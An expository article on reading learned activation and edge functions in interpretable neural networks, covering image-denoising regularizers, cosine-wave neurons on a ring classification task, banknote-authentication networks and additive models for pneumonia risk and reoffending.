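A function that can't decrease can't return to zero once it has risen. At best it levels off, and then it removes as much from a strong edge as from a faint one. *Learning Weakly Convex Regularizers for Convergent Image-Reconstruction Algorithms* (Goujon, Neumayer and Unser, 2023) allows φ to decrease, but with a slope no steeper than −1. The penalty is then no longer convex on its own, but for denoising, the distance term ½‖x − y‖² curves upwards just enough to keep the sum convex, so there is still one best image.

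All 60 filters share one learned curve, stretched or compressed separately for each filter. Like the second function in the earlier table, the curve follows the response closely near zero and returns to almost zero for large responses, which removes noise while keeping strong edges.

The researchers' constraints shaped some features of this curve. It is symmetric because they required symmetry, and its steepest descent is exactly −1, the limit, so training might have produced a steeper one without that limit. But the penalty never falls as responses grow, even though they didn't require this. None of the filters in this network amplifies anything, a clear difference from Chen and Pock's hats and hills.

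When Goujon and colleagues gave each filter its own curve, some of the curves oscillated. Not every penalty still had a single basin, so some may have risen and then fallen again. The gain was less than 0.05 dB, so the oscillations together contributed almost nothing, yet someone inspecting the curves could easily have invented a purpose for each one. This is a reason to be a little more careful with Chen and Pock's shapes too. Their learned functions added 0.30 dB as a group, but that doesn't show that each unusual curve was needed.

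On average, the shared curve stretches in proportion to the noise level, so a response has to be larger to be kept in a noisier image. Models trained for a single noise level did no better.

The next table compares scores on the standard set of 68 test photographs, at the same noise level of 25. Total variation is an older method that penalises the absolute difference between neighbouring pixels.

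| Method | What φ may do | Score (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Fixed in advance | 27.48 |
| Goujon and colleagues, 2022 | Rise or stay level | 28.11 |
| Goujon and colleagues, 2023 | Fall with a slope of −1 at most | 28.69 |
| Chen and Pock, five stages | Anything, and differently at each stage | 28.92 |
| Prox-DRUNet, a deep network | No single-variable functions to plot | 29.18 |

Differences of a few hundredths mean little here, because BM3D scores 28.56 in one paper and 28.60 in another. Still, the methods clearly gain some accuracy with each loss of readability. Accuracy isn't the only concern in a hospital, however. In the 2023 study's CT reconstructions, one image from Prox-DRUNet contained an elongated structure that was absent from the true image and from every other method's reconstruction.

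### One formula for every filter

Later work has simplified the curve further. In *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems*, Hertrich, Wong and colleagues (2025) replace the shared spline with a formula containing one learned number, β, and keep a separate scale for each filter. They consider a shared profile easier to interpret and analyse. *Weakly Convex Ridge Regularization for 3D Non-Cartesian MRI Reconstruction* (Wache, Chaithya G R and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of formula for three-dimensional brain scans.

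With β = 4 and a scale of 1, the resulting φ rises from 0 to 0.75 at z = 0.25, falls in a straight line to 0 at z = 1, and stays there. For any β above 1, large responses are left unchanged. The formula guarantees this, so the plot of the shared curve isn't evidence that the data require it. The evidence comes from the 2023 experiment, in which a flexible spline learned much the same shape. For each filter, training still determines mainly the weights and the threshold above which the filter leaves the image unchanged.

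Wache and colleagues interpret the filters by looking at them. One resembles the simple differences used in total variation, three have alternating bands like wavelets, and another has a centre and a surround of opposite sign, like a blob detector. Their model has 4,729 learned parameters and scored 32.04 dB on simulated one-minute scans. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, scored 32.54 dB with almost 70 million parameters. On scans from a receiver with more coils than in training, the gap narrowed to 0.18 dB.

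We can't identify an object from any of these readings. A strong response from a difference filter could come from the edge of a tumour, a blood vessel or the skull, and the function handles them all the same way. Its output also doesn't depend on the other filters' responses at the same place. Ducotterd and Unser (2025), in *Multivariate Fields of Experts for Convergent Image Reconstruction*, penalise several responses jointly and get better results than comparable models with one-variable functions. Their penalties still have an explicit formula, but one curve per filter is no longer enough to show what the model does.

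## A ring-shaped class boundary: reading six neurons with cosine functions

How neurons combine is easiest to see in a network with two inputs, because each neuron's response map can be drawn in two dimensions. In *Efficient Neural Networks with Discrete Cosine Transform Activations*, Martinez-Gost, Pepe and colleagues (2025) trained such a network to tell whether a point lies in a ring. They used an Expressive Neural Network (ENN), introduced in *ENN* by Martinez-Gost, Pérez-Neira and Lagunas (2023), in which each neuron's learned activation function is a sum of cosine waves. A single neuron can't outline a ring because its response map consists of straight stripes.

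### Curves made of cosine waves

A neuron in an ENN computes its pre-activation z as usual and rescales it to z̄ = N(z + 1)/2, so that the interval from −1 to 1 becomes 0 to N. Its output is

s(z) = F₁·cos(θ) + F₂·cos(3θ) + … + F_Q·cos((2Q − 1)θ), where θ = π(2z̄ − 1)/(2N).

The designer chooses the number of waves, Q, and the resolution, N. Training sets the coefficients F₁ to F_Q. For large N, θ is almost exactly (π/2)(z + 1), so N hardly affects the shape.

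Each coefficient sets the height of one wave, and a negative coefficient turns the wave upside down. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the first wave completes one half-cycle, the second completes three, and the sixth completes eleven. The first few coefficients therefore control the curve's broad shape, and the later ones control its fine detail.

The formula leaves out the even multiples of θ, which halves the number of coefficients but also restricts the curve's shape. Every such curve satisfies s(−z) = −s(z) and is symmetric about z = 1 and z = −1, so its values from 0 to 1 determine all the rest. The curve also never levels off, because adding 2 to z reverses the sign of the output and adding 4 restores it. *LoRa Modulation for Split Learning* (Martinez-Gost, Pérez-Neira and Lagunas, 2023) uses this repetition in a network split between two devices, where one computes z and sends it by radio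 and the other applies the curve. The sender can fold any z back into the basic interval, as long as it also transmits whether the sign has changed.

A neuron's weights and bias determine which part of its curve the data reach. If the curve rises from −1 to 1, it must fall from 1 to 3. A neuron with a visited range of −1 to 3 therefore has a hump, while one that stays between −1 and 1 has only a slope. In their plots for the ring, Martinez-Gost and colleagues mark each neuron's visited range with vertical lines. The curve keeps rising and falling beyond those lines only because it is made of cosines.

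### Six neurons and one ring

The ring network learned from 400,000 points drawn uniformly at random from a square where both inputs run from −1 to 1. It had six hidden neurons and one output neuron, with Q = 6 and N = 512. Each neuron has one weight per input, a bias and six coefficients, so the network has 67 learned parameters.

After training, all six hidden neurons had the same two-peaked curve, but their incoming weights pointed in different directions. The output neuron learned an S-shaped curve like a sigmoid, which pushes the result towards one of the two class labels, −1 and 1.

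Martinez-Gost and colleagues explain the ring with response maps, which they call bumps. The two peaks of a hidden neuron's curve appear in its map as two parallel high stripes, one on each side of the centre, with a low strip between them. Rotating the weights rotates the stripes without changing their distance from the centre, so all the stripes touch the same circle. The output neuron adds the six maps, and its S-shaped function assigns high totals to one class and low totals to the other.

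An invented example shows why the total is a ring and not just a tangle of stripes. Let t be a point's distance from the centre along the neuron's own direction, and let the curve be 2t² − t⁴. It is 0 at the centre, peaks at 1 when t is 1 or −1, and drops below zero beyond about 1.41. Three neurons, pointing at 0°, 60° and 120°, make these contributions:

| Point | Neuron at 0° | Neuron at 60° | Neuron at 120° | Total |
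|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance 1, at 0° | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.88 |
| Distance 1, at 45° | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.88 |
| Distance 1, at 90° | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.88 |
| Distance 2, at 0° | −8 | 1 | 1 | −6 |

Each neuron's contribution depends on the direction of the point, but the sum depends only on the point's distance r from the centre, and equals 3r² − 1.125r⁴. The ring appears only when the contributions are added, as the product did with the two parabolas. If the output neuron's threshold is 1.5, the ring class contains every point between r = 0.82 and r = 1.41.

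The two peaks match, which is weak evidence that the network learned the symmetry of the task through training. The ring does need both sides treated alike, but the cosine formula makes every curve symmetric about z = 1, so a bias of 1 is enough to give a neuron two equal stripes.

### Changing the number of neurons

Under this explanation, each neuron supplies one pair of parallel stripes, so n evenly spaced neurons should give a ring with 2n sides. Martinez-Gost and colleagues found this pattern in smaller networks, where four neurons produced a boundary resembling an octagon and two produced a square ring. These results are better evidence for the explanation than the plots of the six curves, because a wrong account of how the maps combine would probably have given the wrong number of sides.

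The invented curve reproduces the square. With only the neurons at 0° and 90°, the total is 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1.41, 0), although both points are the same distance from the centre, so the high region stretches into the corners. Adding the third neuron removes the corners completely, because the invented curve contains only second and fourth powers of t. The octagon suggests that the learned curves have sharper features, since four evenly spaced neurons with the invented curve would give a round ring.

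Adding neurons beyond six brought less and less improvement. In a network with 20 hidden neurons, all the curves were again identical, and the neurons pointed in pairs of matching directions, so half of them were redundant.

Part of the spread in directions may not come from training. In the 2023 version, Martinez-Gost and colleagues deliberately started the hidden neurons with weights in different directions and every curve as a straight line. But their starting weights for four neurons lie along only three lines, so they couldn't produce an octagon without further training.

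Two directions can give a perfectly round ring if the output function rises and then falls. Two neurons with the curve t², at right angles, add up to x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the centre, which is the same at every point on a circle around it. An ENN could learn an output function that turns this sum into a ring, and the cosine formula suits parabolas well, since a single wave stays within 0.05 of 1 − t² for all t between −1 and 1. Martinez-Gost and colleagues describe the square as essentially the best ring that two directions can give, which is true only if the output function keeps rising.

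Aziznejad, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Networks with Trainable Activations and Controlled Lipschitz Constant*, had trained a network that worked much like this. It learned to separate the inside of a circle from the outside, using 1,000 training points and learned functions made of straight segments. The researchers expected two hidden neurons to learn parabola-like curves, and the plots showed that they did. With 23 parameters, the network classified 98.54% of points correctly, compared with 98.15% for a network with ten rectifiers and 41 parameters. So a round boundary doesn't require two-peaked curves. Those curves belong to one solution, in which the hidden neurons create the rise and fall and the output neuron only applies a threshold.

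### Reading complexity from the coefficients

The six learned curves are smooth, which suggests that the fast waves contribute little. Martinez-Gost and colleagues tested this by reducing Q from 6 to 3, leaving waves with one, three and five half-cycles. The network still formed a ring and reached 97.0% accuracy.

Pérez-Neira, Martinez-Gost and Lagunas (2025) explain in *Before AI Takes Over* why the coefficients are convenient for reading a neuron. The waves are orthogonal, which means the product of any two different waves averages to zero over the basic interval. Removing one wave therefore leaves the best values of the other coefficients unchanged, and the resulting error depends only on the coefficient removed. In the formula above, removing a wave with coefficient F produces a mean squared error of F²/2, which is 0.02 for a coefficient of 0.2.

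This separation requires pre-activations that cover the interval evenly. It can fail badly when the visited range is narrow, although Pérez-Neira and colleagues say that it holds for any input distribution. If z stays between −0.5 and 0.5, the first two waves have a correlation of 0.96 in absolute value, so one can largely replace the other. Two networks could then have quite different coefficients but almost the same curve over that range.

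The number of coefficients also reflects how well cosines suit a curve, not just how complicated the curve is. A straight line needs every wave, though the second is only a ninth as tall as the first. A sudden step needs much taller fast waves. When Martinez-Gost and colleagues increased the number of waves from 6 to 10 in a classifier, the output curve became steeper but had larger ripples beside the step. Those ripples come from cutting off the sum and have no meaning for the task. In another test, Pérez-Neira and colleagues used 6 coefficients for a signal distortion and 32 for its inverse, though the inverse has the same graph with its axes swapped.

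In radio engineering, researchers can compare a learned cosine curve with the correct one. Martinez-Gost, Pérez-Neira and Lagunas (2026), in *The DCT Neuron for Estimation and Compensation of Amplitude Distortions in OFDM*, simulated an amplifier that distorts a signal's strength before it travels along several paths to a receiver. A single neuron with six coefficients learned the distortion from 2,048 samples and matched the true curve almost perfectly, even when the noise was as strong as the signal. This neuron has two advantages over the hidden neurons in the ring network. Its horizontal axis is a known quantity, signal strength, and the researchers fix the overall size of the channel so that it can't trade off against the height of the curve.

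### Removing waves from a trained network

Pruning often removes whole neurons or connections, including the edge functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks. Martinez-Gost and colleagues instead remove individual waves, setting a coefficient to zero if its square is below a threshold. They tested this on a deep network that reproduces a photograph from pixel positions, not on the ring. Removing 20% of the coefficients left the mean squared error at 0.00080. Removing 40% raised it to 0.00085, and removing 50% raised it to 0.0020.

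The coefficients make up only about 3% of the 180,247 parameters in each image network, which has four hidden layers of 240 neurons. Nearly all the rest are weights, so removing 40% of the coefficients removes little more than 1% of the network's parameters.

Pruning never removed the slowest wave and most often removed the two middle waves, with five and seven half-cycles. The fastest waves survived more often than those two, perhaps because a photograph contains sharp detail, so fast waves may not matter least. The pruning threshold also ignores the outgoing weights, which can magnify a small coefficient.

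### Comparisons with other small networks

Martinez-Gost and colleagues compared the ENN with three other designs on five two-input classification tasks, including the ring. They gave each model about the same number of parameters:

- A network with ordinary rectifiers had 17 hidden neurons, since it spent nothing on learned functions.
- A Fourier network had six hidden neurons, and each learned function combined sines and cosines at two frequencies.
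- A Kolmogorov-Arnold network had quadratic splines with a grid size of 3.

The ENN remained accurate on all five tasks, while the other models got worse as the class regions became more complicated. But with only 67 parameters, the splines have very few pieces. The researchers also trained every model with the same learning rate, which may not suit them equally. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network has one function per connection, so at a fixed width its first layer grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, contrary to the researchers' claim that the network's size grows exponentially.

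Training can greatly affect these comparisons, as the 2023 results show. Networks with fixed activation functions had to learn a multiple of x₁² + x₂², and all three versions had a mean squared error of 0.22. Always predicting the average would have given an error below 0.05, so these networks had failed to train properly. The ENN's error was 0.0000095.

The ENN also had the lowest errors on the photographs, where each model had about 180,000 parameters. For one picture, its error was 0.00027, compared with 0.010 for SIREN (a network designed for this task that uses fixed sine functions), 0.033 for the Kolmogorov-Arnold network and 0.089 for rectifiers. Again, the researchers didn't tune the settings separately for each model. Bohra (2020), in *Learning Activation Functions in Deep (Spline) Neural Networks*, found that learned functions helped less as networks got deeper. On a signal-recovery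 task, their advantage over rectifiers became negligible at ten layers.

### Curves without an effect, and maps nobody can draw

Some hidden neurons in an ENN have curves but no net effect on the answer. On one task, Martinez-Gost and colleagues found that only one of six hidden neurons was active; the other five had flat response maps. On other tasks, pairs of neurons had identical maps and opposite outgoing weights, so they cancelled each other out. Each neuron in such a pair might still look important in a plot, and switching off just one would change the output.

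To find duplicates automatically, Martinez-Gost and colleagues compare the coefficients of two neurons and then measure the angle between their incoming weights. This works for the 20-neuron ring, but the angle leaves out the biases, which shift the stripes, and the lengths of the weight vectors, which set the spacing between stripes. The check isn't useful in deep layers, where it finds hardly any duplicates because each neuron has hundreds of weights and almost every pair of weight vectors is nearly perpendicular.

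The response maps also depend on having two inputs. With three inputs, the stripes become slabs in a block, and with hundreds, they can't be drawn. Martinez-Gost and colleagues chose two-input tasks for this reason and left standard datasets to later work.

Even with two inputs, most shapes are harder to read than a ring. A ring looks the same from every direction, so all the neurons can use the same curve, and a reader who understands one map understands the rest. Bohra trained networks with as few as four hidden neurons to recognise points inside an S-shaped region. The S looks the same only after a half-turn, so the four neurons need not share a curve. A reader would have to add up four different patterns of stripes to explain the boundary.

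## Forged banknotes: reading the role of each input from a trained network

A network with too many inputs for response maps can still be readable if each input first passes through its own edge function. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration with forged banknotes in *Scalable Partial Explainability in Neural Networks via Flexible Activation Functions*. They used the curves of these functions to judge how much each input mattered, and added a useless input to see what its curves would look like.

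### Four measurements of a banknote

Lohweg (2012) published the data, which describe 1,372 genuine and forged banknote-like specimens. Most real banknotes include intaglio printing, which leaves very fine, sharp lines that copiers and office printers reproduce badly. Lohweg, Gillich and Schaede (2008), in *Authentication of security documents, in particular of banknotes*, proposed detecting this sharpness with a wavelet transform, which separates the coarse shapes in an image from its fine detail. The detail comes out as a long list of numbers called coefficients. Three of the four measurements in the data describe the histogram of those coefficients:

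- The variance measures how widely they spread.
- The skewness measures how lopsided the histogram is.
- The kurtosis compares its shape with a bell curve.

The fourth measurement is the entropy of the image, roughly how much information it contains. *Detecting Forgery with k-NN*, a university exercise from HTW Dresden, points out that the data's description doesn't explain how to calculate entropy.

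Sun and colleagues rescaled each measurement to the range −1 to 1. They then added a fifth input of random noise, drawn uniformly from the same interval.

### Two units and twelve curves

The network has two units, and its output is

Φ₁(φ₁₁(x₁) + … + φ₁₅(x₅)) + Φ₂(φ₂₁(x₁) + … + φ₂₅(x₅)).

Each φ is an edge function, and each Φ is a learned activation function applied to the sum of five edge functions. These curves replace separate weights and biases. The network classifies a banknote as genuine if its output is closer to 1 than to 0. The design comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which guarantees that a network of this form can fit any continuous function, but allows it up to 11 units for five inputs. This network has two units, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

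Six control points determine each curve, and training can move them sideways as well as up and down. A Gaussian process fills in the rest. This is a statistical model which assumes that a curve has similar heights at nearby positions. A formula called the kernel sets how similar they should be at a distance d:

k(d) = σ²·(1 + d²/(2αl²))^(−α).

Here σ² sets the vertical scale, l sets how far the similarity reaches, and α sets how it fades. The curve is a sum of six bumps with this shape, one centred on each control point. The Gaussian process sets their heights, some of them negative, so that the sum passes near the points.

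The curve needn't pass exactly through the control points, because the model treats part of each point's height as noise. Suppose σ², α and l are all 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. A single control point at height 1 then produces a bump that peaks at 0.8. If two control points are only 0.1 apart, with heights 1 and −1, the curve reaches only about 0.02 and −0.02 at those positions, because the kernel makes such a sudden drop very unlikely. One stray control point therefore can't create a sharp spike. Far from all the control points, the curve returns to zero, so a curve that falls back toward zero at the edge of a plot may do so because of the formula.

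### Following a note through the curves

A reader can trace a note by finding its variance on the horizontal axis of φ₁₁, reading off the height, doing the same for the other four inputs, and adding the heights. If they are 0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0, the total is 0.5, which is the position to look up on Φ₁. If Φ₁ is 0.7 there and unit 2 gives 0.2, the output is 0.9 and the network classifies the note as genuine. Sun and colleagues marked the paths of one genuine and one forged note on all the curves this way.

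They judged a curve's importance by its span, the difference between its highest and lowest values. Unit 1's output spans about 0.8 and unit 2's about 0.25, so they concluded that unit 1 is more decisive. Unit 1's outer curve also tends towards two levels, one for each class. Variance, skewness and kurtosis have the largest effects within unit 1. Kurtosis almost completely dominates unit 2, where its curve changes rapidly between 0 and 0.5. The entropy curves have small spans in both units.

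The two units can be compared directly because their outputs are added without rescaling. Unit 2 may still matter, since it can change the decision whenever unit 1's output falls within a certain band 0.25 wide. The spans don't show how many notes fall in that band. The inner curves can be compared only within a unit, because each outer curve stretches or flattens the sum it receives.

The noise input gives some idea of how large a meaningless curve can be. Its curves contributed extremely little, and Sun and colleagues attributed even that to overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of the training data. An input whose curves are no larger than these probably isn't worth interpreting. But this is only one noise column in one trained network, and its values are spread more evenly than real measurements usually are. Shuffling the entropy values among the notes would make a better control,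 because the shuffled column would have the same distribution as a real input but contain no information about the notes.

### Perfect accuracy on easy data

After about 120 passes through the training data, the network classified every note correctly, both in that data and in the remaining 30%. Sun and colleagues compare this with 99.2% for a support vector machine, an older method that separates classes with the widest possible margin. On the roughly 412 held-out notes, the difference would be about three notes. Those notes served as both validation and test data, so no unused data remained to check the result after any choices based on the validation score.

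The task is easy for other methods too. In *Comparative Analysis Of Machine Learning Based Bank Note Authentication Through Variable Selection*, two methods reached an accuracy of 1.00: a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour method, which gives a note the most common label among the most similar known notes. Logistic regression, which gives every input a straight line instead of a curve, reached 0.98. The bends in Sun and colleagues' curves can therefore matter to the classification of only about two notes in a hundred, so an explanation of every bend would mostly cover details that the task hardly needs.

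Sun and colleagues also found that more units or more control points lowered the network's numerical error. But they acknowledge that the curves then have small variations that are hard to interpret, and that the role of each unit becomes less clear.

### Span and variance can disagree

Span does not account for where the notes lie along the horizontal axis. Suppose there are 100 notes and two inputs, A and B. The curve for A is flat at 0 until it climbs to 1 at the far right, and 99 notes lie on the flat part while one lies at the top. The curve for B is a straight line from −0.3 to 0.3, and the notes are spread evenly along it.

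| Input | Span of the curve | Variance of its contribution over the notes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0099 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.03 |

Span ranks A first, while variance ranks B first by a factor of three. (Variance here means the statistical variance of a curve's output, not the banknote measurement of that name.) Yang and colleagues scale every curve to the same average square and then compare outgoing weights, which is in effect a ranking by variance.

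Rescaling inputs to run from −1 to 1 can easily produce curves like A, because one note with an extreme value crowds all the others into a small part of that range. This matters for the kurtosis curve in unit 2, whose rapid change between 0 and 0.5 is important only if a fair number of notes have values inside that interval or on both sides of it.

Variance is the better measure for describing what the network does with most notes. Someone looking for a rare kind of forgery might care more about A, which could be the only input that distinguishes it. Neither measure accounts for the outer curve. If Φ₁ is flat above 2 and the other inputs already add up to 3, raising A's contribution from 0 to 1 does not change Φ₁'s output. A more direct test would replace an input's contribution with its average and count how many classifications change.

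### Three measurements of one histogram

Inputs are easiest to judge one at a time when they vary independently, and these don't seem to. A later patent application on the same approach, KBA-NotaSys' *Authentication of Security Documents and Mobile Device to Carry Out the Authentication*, computes variance, skewness and kurtosis from a single histogram, so a change in printing that alters the histogram can alter all three. Reading the skewness curve on its own means imagining a note whose skewness changes while the other two stay fixed, and such a note may not exist.

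The accuracy figures in *Comparative Analysis Of Machine Learning Based Bank Note Authentication Through Variable Selection* are also evidence that the inputs depend on one another. Kurtosis has a correlation of only 0.16 with the class label, yet adding it to variance and skewness raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 0.88 to 0.99. An input so weakly correlated with the label could hardly raise accuracy that much if it varied independently of the others, so its main use is probably to correct for them. Naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, reached only 0.84.

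When inputs are correlated, training can divide the credit between them more or less arbitrarily, so the spans of these three curves don't reliably show how important each input is on its own.

Entropy has a nearly flat curve but carries information about forgery, which skewness makes redundant. Several results indicate that a classifier can do without entropy. The decision rules in *A Nested Genetic Algorithm for Explaining Classification Data Sets with Decision Rules* (2022) never use it, and its correlation with the label is about −0.02. But in the comparative analysis, the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.89 with variance and kurtosis alone, and 0.98 with entropy added. When it also had skewness, it scored 1.00 with or without entropy. In Sun and colleagues' network, entropy and the noise input both have small curves, although the noise input carries no information, so the curves alone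 don't distinguish a redundant input from a useless one.

### Which label means genuine?

In unit 1, the skewness curve dips slightly and then rises. From this curve and the outer curve, Sun and colleagues concluded that lower skewness makes a note more likely to be classified as genuine.

That depends on what the labels 0 and 1 stand for, and users of the data disagree. Sun and colleagues use 1 for genuine notes, as does *banknote2*, the documentation for a copy of the data in the R programming language. But *Hyperparameter-Free Neurochaos Learning Algorithm for Classification* (2025) lists the 762 notes labelled 0 as genuine and the 610 labelled 1 as forged, and the comparative analysis uses the same coding. HTW Dresden refers its students to a blog post for the meaning of the labels.

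In the comparative analysis, skewness has a correlation of −0.44 with the label, so lower skewness tends to go with label 1. Sun and colleagues' reading matches this, which suggests that they used the labels unchanged. If 1 means forged, they read the curve correctly but confused genuine notes with forged ones.

The printing process suggests that this is what happened. Sharp lines produce large wavelet coefficients, so genuine notes should have the higher variance. High variance goes with label 0 (the correlation between variance and label is −0.72). This isn't conclusive, because the published numbers aren't plain variances. One of the genetic algorithm's rules has a variance threshold of −3.368, and a variance can't be negative.

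### Simpler functions, checked against known rules

Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues (2021), in *NEWRON*, also give each input of a neuron its own learned function, but they allow much simpler shapes. Their general formula is

y = f(G(h₁(x₁), …, hₙ(xₙ))),

where hᵢ processes input i, G combines the results, and f is applied last. An ordinary neuron fits this formula, with hᵢ multiplying its input by a weight and G adding up the products. So does each of Sun and colleagues' units. In the new neurons that Siciliano and colleagues test, G is a sum, and f is left out except at the network's output. They try three kinds of h:

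- A step jumps between 0 and 1 at a learned threshold.
- A sigmoid makes the same change gradually.
- A product of two S-shaped curves can also form a bell.

Steps let a neuron count how many conditions are met. In one example, a puzzle has six inputs, each a whole number from 1 to 4, and the answer is yes if exactly two inputs equal 1. Steps at 1.1 detect the inputs equal to 1, and the first neuron counts them. In the next layer, one neuron checks that the count is above 1.9 and another that it is below 2.1. The output is yes only when both checks succeed.

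Siciliano and colleagues tested the neurons on 23 classification datasets. On the puzzle, step networks reached 100%, compared with 82.7% for a decision tree and 87.6% for an ordinary network. Their best version reached 82.6% on a large census dataset, while boosted decision trees, which are hard to read, reached 87.5%. They used no validation set and acknowledge that some of the networks may have overfitted.

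Siciliano and colleagues' most useful checks used artificial data with known rules. In one dataset, points belonged to class 1 if x₁² + x₂² was less than ½. A single neuron learned a bell-shaped curve for each input, centred on 0 with a height of about 30. The prediction was clearly class 1 when the two contributions added up to more than 38. From the curves, they worked out that if one input is 0, the other must lie between −0.65 and 0.65, and that otherwise both may need to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. These limits are close to the true ones, which are ±0.71 when one input is 0 and exactly ±0.5 when the inputs are equal in size. One neuron is enough here because the rule is already a sum of one function per input.

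In another dataset, the class depended on whether the two inputs had the same sign. Both first-layer neurons learned to count how many inputs were zero or less. The output unit added two functions of those counts, and a total of at least −5 clearly indicated class 1.

| Inputs | Count | First function | Second function | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0 | −15 | 12.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
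| One positive | 1 | −15 | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| Neither positive | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network assigns class 0 when exactly one input is positive, so class 0 is XOR. Siciliano and colleagues derive this rule correctly but call it the opposite of XOR and conclude that class 1 is XOR. They recovered the right boundary but swapped the names of its two sides. A similar swap may have happened with the banknotes.

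With real data, Siciliano and colleagues could only compare their readings with existing knowledge. For iris flowers, the network had its clearest thresholds for petal length and width, which agrees with other methods. A heart disease network built from step functions gave a much longer rule, which classifies a patient as healthy if at least five of the nine conditions in one list and at least six of the ten in another hold. The researchers say they aren't competent to judge this medically, but they note that higher age and blood pressure count towards disease, as one would expect.

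Other parts of the rule are less reassuring. A cholesterol level of 369 or more appears as a sign of health in the first list, and a level below 254 appears as one in the second. Few patients have cholesterol as high as 369, so the first of these steps probably gives the same output for almost everyone, although its curve spans the whole range from 0 to 1.

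## Additive models: one curve for each input

An additive model is like the banknote network without its outer curves. It has one learned function for each input and simply adds up the results:

y = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n),

where β is a constant. Statisticians have fitted such models since the 1980s, first with splines and later with large collections of small decision trees. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each input its own small neural network and trained all of these networks together. An additive model is also the simplest Kolmogorov-Arnold network, with a single layer of edge functions and one unit that adds them up.

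### Why the curves are exact

If x_j moves from a to b while the other inputs stay fixed, no other term in the sum changes, so the output changes by f_j(b) − f_j(a), whatever the values of the other inputs. When a curve has height 0.1 at a and 0.4 at b, the move adds 0.3 to the output. The curves and β together are the whole model, so Agarwal and colleagues are right to call the plots an exact description of how it makes a prediction. The horizontal axis is a named input and the height is its contribution to the output, so a reader can interpret the curve without knowing any incoming or outgoing weights.

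Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another doesn't change the model's prediction, so the height of each curve is arbitrary. Like Yang and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues fix this by shifting every curve to an average of zero. They then adjust β to make up the difference.

When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the sum is the logarithm of the odds. A contribution of +1 then multiplies the odds by 2.7 for everyone, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. A 10% risk rises to 23%, and a 50% risk to 73%.

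The small networks come in two kinds. One has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 rectifiers and tends to learn smooth curves. The other has a single layer of 1,024 units that compute g(eʷ(x − b)), where g is a rectifier with an upper limit. A modest change in w can make the slope, eʷ, very steep, so the curve can jump. Agarwal and colleagues wanted curves that could jump because medical data often contain real jumps. They also overlay the curves of many separately trained models and shade the background by the amount of data, so readers can see which input values the data cover.

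### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known additive model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. The study used records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, and the model had 46 inputs, such as age, temperature and blood tests. The model's curves came from small decision trees instead of neural networks.

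The table compares models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (unrestricted) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (unrestricted) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs of inputs | 0.858 |

So the readable models lost no accuracy on these data. Most of the curves also agreed with medical knowledge. For example, the risk from body temperature was low between 36°C and 40°C and rose sharply above 40.5°C.

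But the asthma curve showed a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. In the 1990s, a rule-based system had learned the same thing from pneumonia data, and researchers traced it to the care these patients received. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 11% of patients without asthma die, while patients with asthma die 20% of the time under ordinary care and 5% of the time under intensive care. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care, the records contain only the 5% rate for them, which is lower than the 11% for other patients.

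The curve accurately shows that the model subtracts from the predicted risk of anyone with asthma, and it matches the records. But it is a wrong guide to admission, because sending these patients home would remove the treatment that kept them alive. Caruana (2022) calls this a good model for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen under existing care, but one that needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

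An additive model is easy to repair. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They suspect the same problem with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also appeared to lower risk. The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. They could have corrected the asthma effect, but they had no way of knowing what else the networks had learned.

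Other odd curves came from record-keeping. The heart-rate curve hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute, a range in which no patient had a recorded value. Hospital staff had apparently entered all normal heart rates as 0. In a separate model of deaths in intensive care, Agarwal and colleagues found a sudden dip in risk at a blood-oxygen ratio of 332. This was the average value, which someone had filled in for patients without a measurement, and most of those patients were healthier.

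### Race and reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts have used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, including whether they reoffended. When Agarwal and colleagues trained an additive model to predict reoffending, its race curve was higher for Black defendants than for white or Asian defendants. They suggest keeping race as an input during training and then setting its curve to zero. They argue that if race is left out from the start, its effect is likely to spread to other inputs correlated with it.

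Another version of the model has separate curves for men and women. In that version, the seriousness of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women as for men, and the race curves differed between the sexes. The ordinary model has only one race curve, and since 81% of the defendants were men, it mostly describes men.

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted the same data with several kinds of additive model. The best of them had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. Boosted trees that could combine inputs also reached 0.745, and a random forest only 0.674. Yet the curves disagreed about basic questions:

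- Splines gave race a strong effect, while a tree-based method that always improves the most useful input next gave it almost none.
- Splines showed risk rising steeply with the length of a defendant's stay in jail, while a method that penalises every change in height gave a flat line.

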